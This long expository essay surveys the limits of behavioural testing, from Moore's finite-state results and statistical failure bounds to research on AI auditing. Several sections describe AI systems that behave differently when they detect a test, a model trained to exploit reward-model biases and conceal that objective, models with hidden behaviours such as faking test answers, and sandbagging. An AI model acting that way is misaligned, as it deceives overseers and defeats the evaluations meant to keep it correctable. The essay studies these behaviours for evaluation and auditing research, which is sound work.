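Edward Moore proved in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that for any finite experiment on a finite-state machine, there is another machine that would have given the same results but behaves differently on some other input. If the experiment consists of pressing a button 3,600 times and watching a light, the other machine could count the presses and reverse the light from press 3,601 onwards. Testing many identical copies of the machine, or choosing each press in response to the previous results, doesn't help, because the other machine only has to count past the longest run of presses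 on any one copy.

This machine resembles Kripke's quus, which matches addition until one of the numbers reaches 57. Real devices often contain counters, so quus is less contrived than it looks. Trial software that stops working after 30 days would pass any test that lasted a week.

### What a limit on the number of states buys

Moore's other machine needs extra states to count, so an observer who knows that a box has too few states to count that far can rule that machine out. Moore also showed that if two machines with at most n states each differ in their behaviour, some test of at most 2n − 1 inputs will make their outputs differ.

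We can prove this by treating the two machines as one collection of up to 2n states. The first round groups states that give the same output for every single input, the second groups states that give the same outputs for every sequence of two inputs, and so on. If a round splits no group, later rounds won't either, because every input then takes states in the same group to states that also share a group. The first round leaves at least two groups, unless all the states behave alike, and each later round adds at least one until the splitting stops. There can never be more than 2n groups, so the splitting ends by round 2n − 1. If the starting states of the two machines are still in the same group, the machines give the same outputs for every input sequence, however long.

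If the box has at most n states, an observer who can reset it between trials can therefore determine its behaviour by trying every sequence of 2n − 1 inputs and noting the output after each input. A corridor agent with only one state has no memory, and the formula gives a length of one, so testing each of the 20 inputs once is enough. If the agent might have two states, the observer needs to try all 8,000 sequences of three inputs. An agent with two states could, for example, seek the coin until it is first in cell 1, and go right on every input after that.

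The number of sequences grows very quickly, even with only two buttons.

| Most states the box can have | Length of each sequence | Number of sequences | Time at a million sequences per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 128 | About a ten-thousandth of a second |
| 10 | 19 | 524,288 | Half a second |
| 20 | 39 | 5.5 × 10^11 | Six days |
| 40 | 79 | 6 × 10^23 | 19 billion years |

A machine with 40 states is tiny. A memory of K bits can be in 2^K different states, so six bits are more than enough for 40. A machine with 100 bits of memory, roughly enough to store 13 typed characters, can have about 10^30 states.

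The limit on the number of states also has to come from outside the tests. Someone who has seen the circuit can work out the limit by counting its bits of memory, much as someone who knows a program's length can rule out a lookup table. The observer also needs a way to reset the machine, since a single press might put it in a state from which it can never reach the others. Starting a new conversation resets most chatbots, but it doesn't reset one that stores memories of earlier conversations.

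Even when the tests succeed, they fix only the machine's behaviour. The MIT lecture shows a two-state machine and a five-state machine that respond identically to every sequence of inputs.

An observer who already has a diagram of how the machine should work needs far fewer tests. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) describes the W-method, Chow and Vasilevskii's classic procedure for comparing a machine with such a diagram. The tester brings the machine to each state in the diagram, tries every sequence of up to k + 1 further inputs, and then applies inputs that would distinguish the diagram's states. If the machine passes and has at most k more states than the diagram, it must match the diagram on every possible input sequence.

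Suppose the diagram shows the ordinary light and the tester allows for two extra states. The tester can reach the "off" state by doing nothing and the "on" state by pressing 1, and can tell them apart by looking at the light. From each state, the tester has to try every sequence of up to three presses. Twelve trials are enough: the four sequences of three presses that start with 0, and the eight sequences of four presses that start with 1. One of these is four presses of 1, which exposes the trick box. But each extra state the tester allows for doubles the number of trials, so allowing for 38 would require about 8 × 10^11 trials.

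Kocsis and colleagues extend the method to other kinds of machine, including non-deterministic ones. These tests still depend on assumptions about which faulty machines are possible.

### Learning a machine by asking about it

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm can learn an unknown machine without trying every sequence or starting from a diagram. It relies on two kinds of question, which *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) calls membership queries and equivalence queries. A membership query is about how the machine responds to a particular sequence, and an observer can answer it by trying that sequence. An equivalence query is about whether a proposed complete machine behaves like the real one on every input. If it doesn't, the answer includes a counterexample, an input on which the two differ.

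The trick box shows how the queries work together. An observer tries a few short sequences and finds that 1 turns the light on and 0 turns it off. The observer proposes the ordinary light, which is the simplest machine that fits. The proposal is rejected with the counterexample 1, 1, 1, 1, which leaves the box's light off. The observer then compares the box after one, two and three presses of 1. The light is on each time, but one more press turns it off only after three, and two more presses leave it off only after two. The box must therefore be in a different state each time, which makes four states including the starting one, and the observer's next proposal is correct.

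The number of queries L* needs grows polynomially with the size of the machine and the length of the counterexamples, so it doesn't double with every extra state, according to the University of Oxford's *DFA learning* notes. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) gives a bound for a newer algorithm. With k possible inputs, n states and counterexamples of length at most m, the algorithm needs on the order of kn² + n log m tests and at most n − 1 equivalence queries. For a box with two buttons and 40 states, kn² is 3,200, while trying every sequence would take 6 × 10^23 trials.

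Most of this saving comes from the counterexamples. Consider a two-button lock that opens for only one sequence of 40 presses. It is a finite-state machine with 42 states. Angluin proves that a learner who can try sequences and propose machines, but gets no counterexample when a proposal is wrong, may need 2^40 − 1 queries, or about 1.1 trillion, because each wrong guess rules out one combination. With counterexamples, one equivalence query is enough. The learner proposes a lock that never opens, and the only possible counterexample is the combination.

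Anyone who can answer equivalence queries reliably must already know what the machine does on every input, or have another way to compare it with the proposal. Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect this even of an expert. Kocsis and colleagues mention that people often use tests such as the W-method instead, which again requires a limit on the number of states.

Angluin suggested drawing inputs at random and accepting the proposed machine if its responses to all of them match the real one's. The learner can no longer be sure of finding the right machine, but will probably find one whose responses rarely differ from it on inputs drawn in the same way. If the trick box needs 40 presses in a row, the learner will almost certainly conclude that it is an ordinary light. That is a good approximation in the sense that a random sequence of 40 presses has less than one chance in a trillion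 of revealing the difference.

### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Random tests can also put an upper limit on how often a system fails, without any assumptions about its states. Suppose a developer draws N inputs independently from the situations in which people will use the system, and it handles all of them correctly. A system with a failure rate of ε has a probability of (1 − ε)^N of passing every test. For N = 10,000 and ε = 0.0003, this probability is about 5%, and it is lower for higher failure rates. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.0003. For other large values of N, the limit is close to 3/N.

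"95% confidence" describes the method rather than this particular system, so the developer can't conclude that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. That probability also depends on how common failure rates above the limit are among systems of this kind. If nearly all of them fail often, a clean result is more likely to be luck.

The size of the input space doesn't appear in the calculation. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive 50,000^100 prompts of 100 tokens, or about 10^470. Ten thousand tests cover roughly one in 10^466 of them, yet the limit of 3 in 10,000 is as reliable as it would be for a system with a million possible inputs. The limit applies to the share of uses that end in failure, so the number of prompts that cause failure can still be enormous. If all 10^470 prompts were equally likely, a failure rate of 0.0003 would mean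 more than 10^466 bad ones.

A low failure rate can still mean many failures. If people use the system a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.0003 means 300 failures a day. To show by testing that the rate is below one in a billion, the developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

The limit holds only if the tests resemble the inputs the system will get in use. The corridor agent that always goes right would pass 10,000 tests drawn from its training, in which the coin always lies in cell 5. The developer could be confident that the agent will reach the coin at least 99.97% of the time, as long as coins stay in cell 5. If someone starts putting coins anywhere in the corridor, the agent will go the wrong way on half the inputs.

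Smaller differences between the tests and real use matter too. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users write in a language that the developer left out of the tests. The chatbot might fail every one of them, so the developer can only conclude that the overall failure rate is below about 1.03%, 34 times the original limit. The failure rate is easier to bound if every kind of input appears in the tests. For example, if no input is more than ten times as common in real use as in the tests, the failure rate in use can be at most ten times the rate in the tests, which gives a limit of 0.3%.

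The tests also have to be independent. Ten thousand rewordings of the same hundred questions are closer to a hundred tests than to ten thousand. And whoever marks the answers has to notice the failures, because missing half of them would double the upper limit on the failure rate.

A developer who is worried about a particular kind of request can test it more heavily. If 1% of requests are about chemistry, only about 100 out of 10,000 random tests will be. Even if the system passes them all, its failure rate on chemistry could be as high as 3%. If the developer devotes 5,000 of the tests to chemistry and the system passes them all, that limit falls to 0.06%. The limit for everything else rises from 0.03% to 0.06%, because only 5,000 tests remain. This is worthwhile if failures on chemistry questions do more harm, but the developer has to know in advance which kind of request to test more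 heavily.

### When the system can recognise a test

Tests can also differ from real use in a way that affects the system's behaviour. Suppose the corridor's walls are grey during tests and white in real use. There are now 40 possible inputs, and an observer who has tried all the grey ones has covered only half. An agent could seek the coin whenever the walls are grey and run away from it whenever they are white, and no test in a grey corridor would reveal this.

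*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises the problem. An evaluation regime is a testing procedure that lets the evaluator observe only a finite set of interaction histories. An alignment hypothesis specifies how the system acts in every possible history, whether its actions come from a reward function, a set of preferences or a list of rules. Each hypothesis implies a policy that can depend on both the history so far and a signal, such as the colour of the walls. The system is evaluation-aware if its actions depend on a signal that carries any information about whether it is in a test.

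A system can fit this definition without having any concept of a test. An agent that learned to navigate by following grey walls might get lost in a white corridor. Santos-Grueiro calls this fragility and distinguishes it from strategic dependence, in which the system uses the signal to pursue different objectives in different situations. The theorem covers both because they can look the same during the tests.

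The theorem assumes that the evaluator observes only finitely many histories, that the hypotheses under consideration include some in which the system's actions depend on the signal, and that at least two hypotheses imply the same behaviour in all the observed histories but different behaviour in others. Under these assumptions, no test within this evaluation regime can tell those two hypotheses apart.

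If two policies give every action the same probability in every tested history, with every signal that can occur in a test, they also give every possible set of test results the same probability. Any rule that uses the results to choose between them is therefore as likely to choose the first policy when the second is true as when the first is true, however many times the tests are run.

The third assumption, that some pair of hypotheses agrees in the tests and differs elsewhere, already contains most of the conclusion. "Seek the coin" and "go right" are such a pair for an observer who sees only the corridor agent's training, and neither depends on a signal. The theorem doesn't show that any particular system has a dangerous alternative that fits its test results. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result and accepts that an evaluator could identify the right hypothesis from a narrow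 enough class, such as one that excludes policies that can use context.

The signal does make a practical difference. Someone who suspects that a box has a trick can press its buttons for longer, and someone who suspects that the corridor agent just goes right can move the coin, but neither remedy works if every new test also has grey walls. The signal also undermines the 3/N limit, because tests that look representative to the developer may not be representative for the system.

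Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated 10 × 10 grid in which an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. In the tests, visible guardrails always surround the bridge. In deployment, they are present only half the time, although the lava is just as deadly. A robust agent avoids the lava either way. A conditional agent, whose objective also includes saving steps, takes the safe path when it detects many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. He simulated 100,000 episodes for each agent in each setting.

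| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Conditional | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The conditional agent failed eight tests, one fewer than the robust agent. Eight failures in 100,000 independent tests would normally justify 95% confidence in a failure rate below about 0.015%, but the conditional agent's failure rate in deployment was more than 3,000 times higher.

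Santos-Grueiro also describes an agent that relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails when they are missing. Falling into the lava therefore would not show that an agent was trying to save steps.

Santos-Grueiro objects to treating a good result on behavioural tests as proof of how a system will behave under all conditions. He doesn't claim that the tests are useless, or that a system which passes them is probably deceiving anyone. Tests can reveal failures and measure performance under the conditions they cover.

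Ordinary training methods can produce a system that behaves differently in tests. Santos-Grueiro demonstrates this with a small language model that behaves one way when its instructions describe an evaluation and another way when they don't. The demonstration doesn't show that training tends to produce such systems, and they may be uncommon, because training tends to favour simple systems and behaving differently in tests requires an extra rule. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient amount of querying can distinguish some altered models from clean ones.

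If an evaluator can't rule out dependence on a signal, it may still be possible to weaken the signal. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much difference it can make. Let I be the mutual information between what the agent observes and whether it is in a test, which measures how much the observations reveal about that. Let V be the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of actions in tests and in deployment. If tests and real uses are equally common, then

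V ≤ √(2I).

If the observations carry no information about whether the agent is being tested or deployed, I is zero and the agent must behave the same way in both settings. If the guardrails are the only clue in the lava world, I is about 0.216 (using natural logarithms), so V can be at most about 0.66. A simpler argument lowers this limit to 0.5. Half of the deployment layouts have guardrails, as the tests do, so the agent can behave differently in at most the other half. The conditional agent's failure rate rose by 48 percentage points, close to the maximum of 50.

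Everything the agent observes is part of I, including the requests, so removing the word "test" from a prompt is not enough if real users never ask such tidy questions. Some language models can already distinguish tests from real use better than chance, which gives developers a reason to copy real conditions as closely as they can, for instance by reusing requests from actual users. This is harder for the situations that worry them most. To find out whether a system would sabotage a power station, a developer has to give it a fake one, which may differ from a real one in ways the system can detect.

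## Predicting choices in a changed environment

A developer who can't reproduce the conditions of real use in a test can still try to predict what a system would do under those conditions from its goal and its beliefs. Both matter. Levine imagines a pizza delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the customer's address. The drone will set the pizza down in traffic even though its goal is correct. Since observers can't infer goals and beliefs together from behaviour alone, suppose we know the goal. Can we then predict what the agent will do when its environment changes?

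Suppose a corridor agent wants to maximise its reward and has learned that going right brings it, because the coin was always in cell 5 during training. The agent may believe that touching the coin produces the reward, or that reaching cell 5 does. Both beliefs fit everything that happened in training. If someone moves the coin to cell 1, the agent will go left if it believes the reward comes from the coin, and right if it believes the reward comes from cell 5.

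### Competent agents with known goals

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far an observer can narrow down such an agent's choices. They represent its beliefs as a structural causal model, in which an equation calculates each variable from other variables and hidden factors. To model someone fixing a variable, we replace its equation with a constant and leave the other equations unchanged. For example, if air pressure determines both a barometer's reading and the weather, we model someone holding the needle at "low" by replacing the equation for the reading, and the chance of rain stays the same.

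Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent always makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own model, and that the observer can see how much utility each decision produced. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every possible decision in the training environment, although the agent can still be wrong about why those results occur.

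An agent is weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some other decision is better according to every model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. Weak predictability is enough for a developer who only needs to exclude one dangerous decision.

### Two models of the same patients

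In the main example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for patients whose recovery also depends on their blood pressure (level 0 or 1). Patients are of five equally common types, but nobody can see a patient's type. In the table, 1 means the patient recovers and 0 means they don't.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Training: treatment 0 | Training: treatment 1 | Pressure fixed at 1, model A: treatment 0 | Model A: treatment 1 | Pressure fixed at 1, model B: treatment 0 | Model B: treatment 1 |
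|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recovery rate | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In training, 40% of patients recover with treatment 0 and 60% with treatment 1, so the system chooses treatment 1. Suppose doctors want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, who are at that level anyway. But nobody has seen how types 2, 3 and 5 respond to either treatment at level 1. Models A and B both fit the training data perfectly but make different predictions for these types. A system with model A will keep choosing treatment 1, while a system with model B will switch to treatment 0.

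Among the training patients who were already at level 1, all those given treatment 1 recovered, compared with only half of those given treatment 0. But these patients may differ from the others in some hidden way, such as fitness, that affects both blood pressure and recovery, so their recovery rates may not apply to the others.

The observer can still put limits on the recovery rates. Out of 100 patients, 40 are usually at level 1. All 40 recover with treatment 1, and the other 60 might all recover or all fail to, so its recovery rate with the second drug is between 40% and 100%. With treatment 0, 20 of the 40 recover, so the rate is between 20% and 80%. The two ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

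Bellot and colleagues prove a theorem that makes this a general test. An observer can rule out a decision if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other decision. They also prove that no method can rule out more decisions with the same data and assumptions. Whenever no decision fails the test, the best decision differs between models that fit the data.

A system's choice can be predicted when the new condition was already common in training. If 80 of the 100 patients were usually at level 1 and recovered at the same rates, at least 80 would recover with treatment 1. At most 60 would recover with treatment 0, made up of 40 of those 80 and all of the other 20. A grounded system would then have to choose treatment 1. At these recovery rates, the two ranges no longer overlap once more than two-thirds of patients are at level 1. In the corridor, by contrast,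 the coin was never in cell 1 during training, so the reward for going either way could be anything from 0 to 1.

The calculation uses the results of each treatment but not how often the system chose it, so anyone who ran the same trials could work out the same ranges. The observer assumes that the system has learned what the trials show, rather than inferring its beliefs from its choices.

### Assumptions that narrow or widen the range

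An observer who knows more about the causes can predict more precisely. If nothing hidden affected both blood pressure and recovery, the rates among the patients at level 1 would apply to everyone, giving 100% for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues show that the ranges also narrow under the weaker assumption that the hidden influences disappear once we compare patients who are alike in some recorded respect, such as age. The system has to share the assumption, because the observer is trying to predict what the system believes.

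Data from other environments can also narrow the ranges. Suppose the new environment will fix both blood pressure and diet. If the system is also grounded in an environment where someone fixed only the diet, the ranges will be at least as narrow as before.

A vague description of the change is much less useful. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns only that blood pressure works differently at a new hospital, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the training data. It helps if the observer and the system both know how common each level of blood pressure is there. But in their example of an older population with 90% of patients at level 1, the observer still can't rule out either treatment.

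Real agents are not perfectly grounded and don't always pick the best option. Bellot and colleagues can allow for both, but their predictions become weaker. With exact grounding, treatment 1 could be at most 0.4 worse than treatment 0 for patients on the second drug. When they let the system's training probabilities be wrong by up to 0.1, a random search found models in which treatment 1 was about 0.55 worse. If an agent ignores small differences in utility, the observer needs a larger gap between the ranges to predict its choice. With 80% of patients at level 1, the gap is 0.2, which is enough for an agent that ignores differences below 0.1. With 70%, the gap is 0.05, which is too small.

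The assumption that the observer knows the system's utility is harder to relax. Suppose the system has learned its own concept of health, and classes as healthy at least 90% of the patients who recover by the doctors' measure. Bellot and colleagues calculate that treatment 1 could then be up to 0.64 worse than treatment 0 by the system's measure. They take this to suggest that informative limits are possible even when a system pursues a proxy for its intended goal. But by their formula, this kind of assumption can never rule out a treatment, however high the percentage. It doesn't limit how often the system classes patients as healthy when they haven't recovered, so treatment 0 might score perfectly by the system's measure. The observer would need to limit both kinds of disagreement.

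### Harm and fairness in the agent's view

An agent's causal model also implies beliefs about what would have happened to someone in other circumstances. Bellot and colleagues use these beliefs to define when an agent sees its own decisions as fair or harmful.

Under the main definition, an agent regards a treatment as fair to women if, according to its model, the women who received it would have done equally well on average had they been men. Suppose 70% of the women recover. The data don't include how the same people would have done as men, so the agent could believe that anything from 0% to 100% of them would have recovered. Their recovery rate as men minus their rate as women therefore lies between −0.7 and 0.3. This range is always one unit wide and includes zero, so an observer can never show from behaviour that the agent considers a decision unfair, or close to fair. Behaviour does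 narrow the range for a different definition, which changes a person's sex while holding everything else about them fixed.

Bellot and colleagues define a treatment as harming someone if that person would have been better off with the alternative. Treatment 1 harms patients of type 3 in training, because they would have recovered with treatment 0. By the paper's theorem, the recovery rates limit how much harm a grounded agent can believe it is causing. For instance, it can't believe that treatment 1 harms more than 40% of patients, because only 40% recover with treatment 0. The paper's introduction is less favourable than the theorem, and groups harm with fairness as something observers can't infer.

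These results concern what the agent's model implies. An agent that only maximises the recovery rate might never consider whether it is harming anyone.

### Recovering a world model from a policy

Observers can learn much more if they can give the agent many different goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at long, multi-step goals, an observer can infer how its environment works from its policy. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, this method starts with known goals and uses the policy to infer a model of the environment.

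Suppose the corridor has no coin, but the floor of cell 3 is slippery, so that going right from there succeeds with an unknown probability p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The observer sets a goal that the agent can achieve in two ways. It can go left first and then make ten attempts to go right from cell 3, with at most r succeeding, or it can go right first and then make ten attempts, with more than r succeeding. The first move shows which of these the agent is aiming for, so nobody has to carry out the ten attempts.

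If p is 0.7, the chance of more than six successes is about 65%, and the chance of more than seven is about 38%. An ideal agent will therefore start by going right when r is 6 and by going left when r is 7. An observer who sees this switch can conclude that p is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts instead of ten, the interval would be only about 0.01 wide.

The theorem also covers agents that make mistakes. Suppose that for every goal with up to n parts, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then the observer can estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

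√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 for goals with 101 parts and 0.0068 for goals with 10,001 parts. The error falls as 1/√n, so goals need about 100 times as many parts to make it ten times smaller.

We can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from how an agent pursues goals that concern only the next step. To get from cell 3 to cell 4 in one move, an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at all such goals even though its policy implies no limit on the transition probabilities.

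Their theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that simpler goals are enough. For agents that act at random, δ must be below 1/2. A limit of this kind is necessary because an agent that tosses a coin to choose its first move and then does its best will achieve at least half the best possible success rate on the either-or goals, whatever p is, even though its first move gives no information about p.

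Bellot and colleagues found that an agent's competence doesn't determine its world model, whereas Richens and colleagues found that it does. The results are compatible because they concern different parts of the model. Richens and colleagues' result concerns the transition probabilities, which describe what follows each action in the present environment. As they point out, these probabilities don't always determine which variable causes which. An agent could therefore achieve every goal in one environment without knowing what would happen if someone changed the mechanism behind one of the environment's variables. If prescribing the second drug were one of the medical system's own actions, its policy for suitable goals could reveal what it expects the drug to do. Richens and colleagues also cite a 2024 theorem showing that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have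 learned a causal model.

The theorem doesn't show how an agent stores its model, or whether it uses the model to plan. The policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities, but so would a giant table listing the right first move for every goal. The recovered model also describes the real environment, which may differ from the agent's picture of it. To recover beliefs that might be false, like the drone's map, Richens and colleagues use the same method but assume that the agent's actions would mostly succeed if its beliefs were true, rather than that the agent succeeds in reality.

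### Do real systems meet the assumptions?

Richens and colleagues tested their method only on a small simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal length, their agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. They still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell at about the predicted rate as the agent became competent at longer goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover the probabilities, at least in simple environments.

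The method also depends on the agent pursuing the goals it is given. Suppose p is 0.5, and an agent values success at "more than r" twice as much as success at "at most r". With ten attempts, it will switch when r is 6 instead of 5, and the observer will wrongly conclude that p is between about 0.55 and 0.65. The theorem treats such a preference as incompetence, because either one lowers the agent's success rate at the stated goal. Real models can have preferences like this. In maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes went out of its way to collect a useless key.

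Those experiments also cast doubt on grounding, since many of the model's wrong moves were consistent with a mistaken map of a small maze. Most models in Everitt and colleagues' block-stacking tests didn't use their full abilities, so it's risky to assume they choose the best option they know of. Developers may also train a system never to take certain actions, however useful it expects them to be. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that such rules would change their predictions.

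The environments are also more complicated. Richens and colleagues assume that an agent can get from any state to any other, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't get it back. They also assume that the transition probabilities stay the same, but people may respond differently to an agent once they get to know it. Bellot and colleagues warn that their limits may be unreliable where feedback is important.

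The negative results are more robust than the positive ones. If an observer can't tell which treatment a perfectly grounded system with a known goal will choose, weakening those assumptions only adds more models to consider. But the theorem counts every model that fits the data, however contrived, and gives none more weight than the others. A developer with good reason to think training favours model A over model B could still make a useful prediction, though not a guaranteed one.

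If the system is a language model, a developer could also describe the second drug to it and ask which treatment it would choose. Bellot and colleagues exclude such answers from their analysis because a system's stated choice may not match its actual choice.

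## Experiments on systems whose objective was known

Researchers can check how well a method for inferring objectives from behaviour works by trying it on a system whose objective somebody already knows. They usually get such a system by training one, although it may not have learned to pursue exactly what the training rewarded.

### What the CoinRun agent was after

In the CoinRun experiments of 2021, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and found that the agents generally ignored it. The agents might have been heading for the end wall or just moving right. To test this, the researchers let an agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, so the wall wasn't its target. Because the agent starts at the left-hand end, neither test shows whether its goal is to move right or to move away from its starting point. Starting it at the right-hand end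 would distinguish these two goals.

The trained system also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. Someone inferring the agent's objective from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, even though the critic is the part of the system that looks most like a represented objective.

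Langosco and colleagues ran similar tests in mazes. They trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour seems to have mattered more than shape, although an agent that avoided red would have done the same. They rewarded another agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless, so it had apparently learned to pursue keys for their own sake.

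An agent that goes to the wrong place may have the wrong goal or may be lost. Langosco and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases in a small grid by calculating, from an agent's path, the probability that it was heading for some square rather than reacting to each position in a fixed way. This probability was 0.9999 both for an agent that went to the goal's old location and for one that followed the goal wherever it moved. It was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. The method worked because the researchers could list every square as a possible goal. They acknowledge that such a list is hard to draw up for larger environments, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable.

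The 2023 follow-up, *CoinRun*, trained an agent with a different method that let it keep learning in the test levels without reward information. This agent went back for a coin in a situation where a standard agent stayed stuck. Both agents had the same rewards in training, so training rewards alone don't determine what an agent will pursue.

### An objective that the model was trained to hide

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, then asked four teams of people to identify the objective. Three of the four succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

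In a common training method, a network called a reward model predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and a language model learns to produce answers that score well. Reward models make mistakes, which a language model can learn to exploit. Marks and colleagues gave their language model the objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, whether or not users would want it. One example was adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

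Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the training and repeat it on Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. The model is first trained on invented documents that describe 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with unnecessary decimal places or film recommendations. It then learns to exploit these biases. Marks and colleagues used example answers and reinforcement learning for this stage, while the replication used pairs of answers and trained the model to prefer the one that exploited more biases. Finally, the model learns not to admit that it exploits them. Concealment fits the objective because one of the biases in the documents is that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws of this kind.

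To test whether the model had acquired one general objective or dozens of separate habits, the trainers left five biases out of the second stage. The finished model exploited those as well, as we would expect if it were trying to please reward models in general. But the documents had also described the five biases, so the model might have learned each habit by reading about it. A version that only imitated high-scoring answers did not extend its behaviour to the five in the same way, so the result depends on the training method as well as the examples.

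Before the third stage, the model explained its behaviour when questioned. When asked why it had also expressed a percentage as odds, it cited a bias in the reward models used in its training. After the third stage, it replied to the same question that it found odds a helpful way to express probabilities. An automated interrogator held 100 conversations with the finished model and got almost no confessions, even when the interrogator had been given the secret or could write the opening words of the model's replies.

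Auditors can also query a language model in ways that ordinary users don't, such as having it write the user's next message or continue a description of a misbehaving assistant. Marks and colleagues found that these two methods revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. In the replication, the rates were close to zero.

Examining the model's internal activity was more promising. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used a tool that separates a network's activity into simpler features, and found one feature that was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by quoting a country's population or by urging someone to vote. The feature was also active on the documents about biases. However, it responded to chemistry and other technical subjects too, and the researchers aren't sure it would have helped a team that didn't already know what to look for, as they did.

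*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the original game to an automated investigator that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. The investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck with an early guess. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised the rate to 42%. Winning depended largely on the training data and the internal activity, so these successes aren't evidence that behaviour alone reveals the objective. The researchers had also used the same game to develop the investigator, which may have inflated its results.

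### Querying a model and reading its internals

A single game can't show which methods work in general, so AuditBench has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia in discussions of policy, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. The trainers made four versions for each behaviour by instilling it with either example conversations or documents describing it, then using either a weaker or a stronger method to stop the model confessing.

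The investigator is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions each model, makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. The table gives its success rate with various tools.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, writing the user's messages, or starting the model's answers | 34.5–35.0% |
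| Continuing raw text, with a second model generating varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a second model generating varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers, with a second model generating varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools only query the model, and they work by trying many more kinds of input. One model gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. An investigator who chats with it as an ordinary user will probably never see this behaviour. But when the model had to write users' messages itself, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts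 on one version and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools for reading the model's internals helped with this behaviour.

Those tools did help with some of the easier models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. One model was sceptical of laws on AI. The investigator noticed this in only one of 16 attempts by chat, in eight with a tool that showed features related to AI governance, and in 15 through raw-text continuation with help from the second model. For models with the stronger training against confession, the tools for reading internals lowered the success rate by about four percentage points.

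This doesn't show that behaviour contains more information than a network's internals. Several of the internal tools recorded the model's activity on only 50 general prompts, and a behaviour that depends on an unusual condition might not arise in any of them. The investigator also misread good evidence. While examining the model that faked programming solutions, it saw a feature related to the format of competitive programming problems, but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might learn much more from the same tools.

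AuditBench is also more a test of inferring untested behaviour than of inferring an objective. It describes one model as secretly wanting users to become attached to it, but an investigator could succeed by noticing that the model steers conversations towards emotional connection, without establishing that it wants anything.

### Adding innocent models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) mixed models that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests, with models that did not, so that an auditor could not do well just by suspecting every model. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when it received a password, to show that it still had the ability it was hiding. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues summarise the result as showing that querying the models was not enough to identify the ones that sandbagged.

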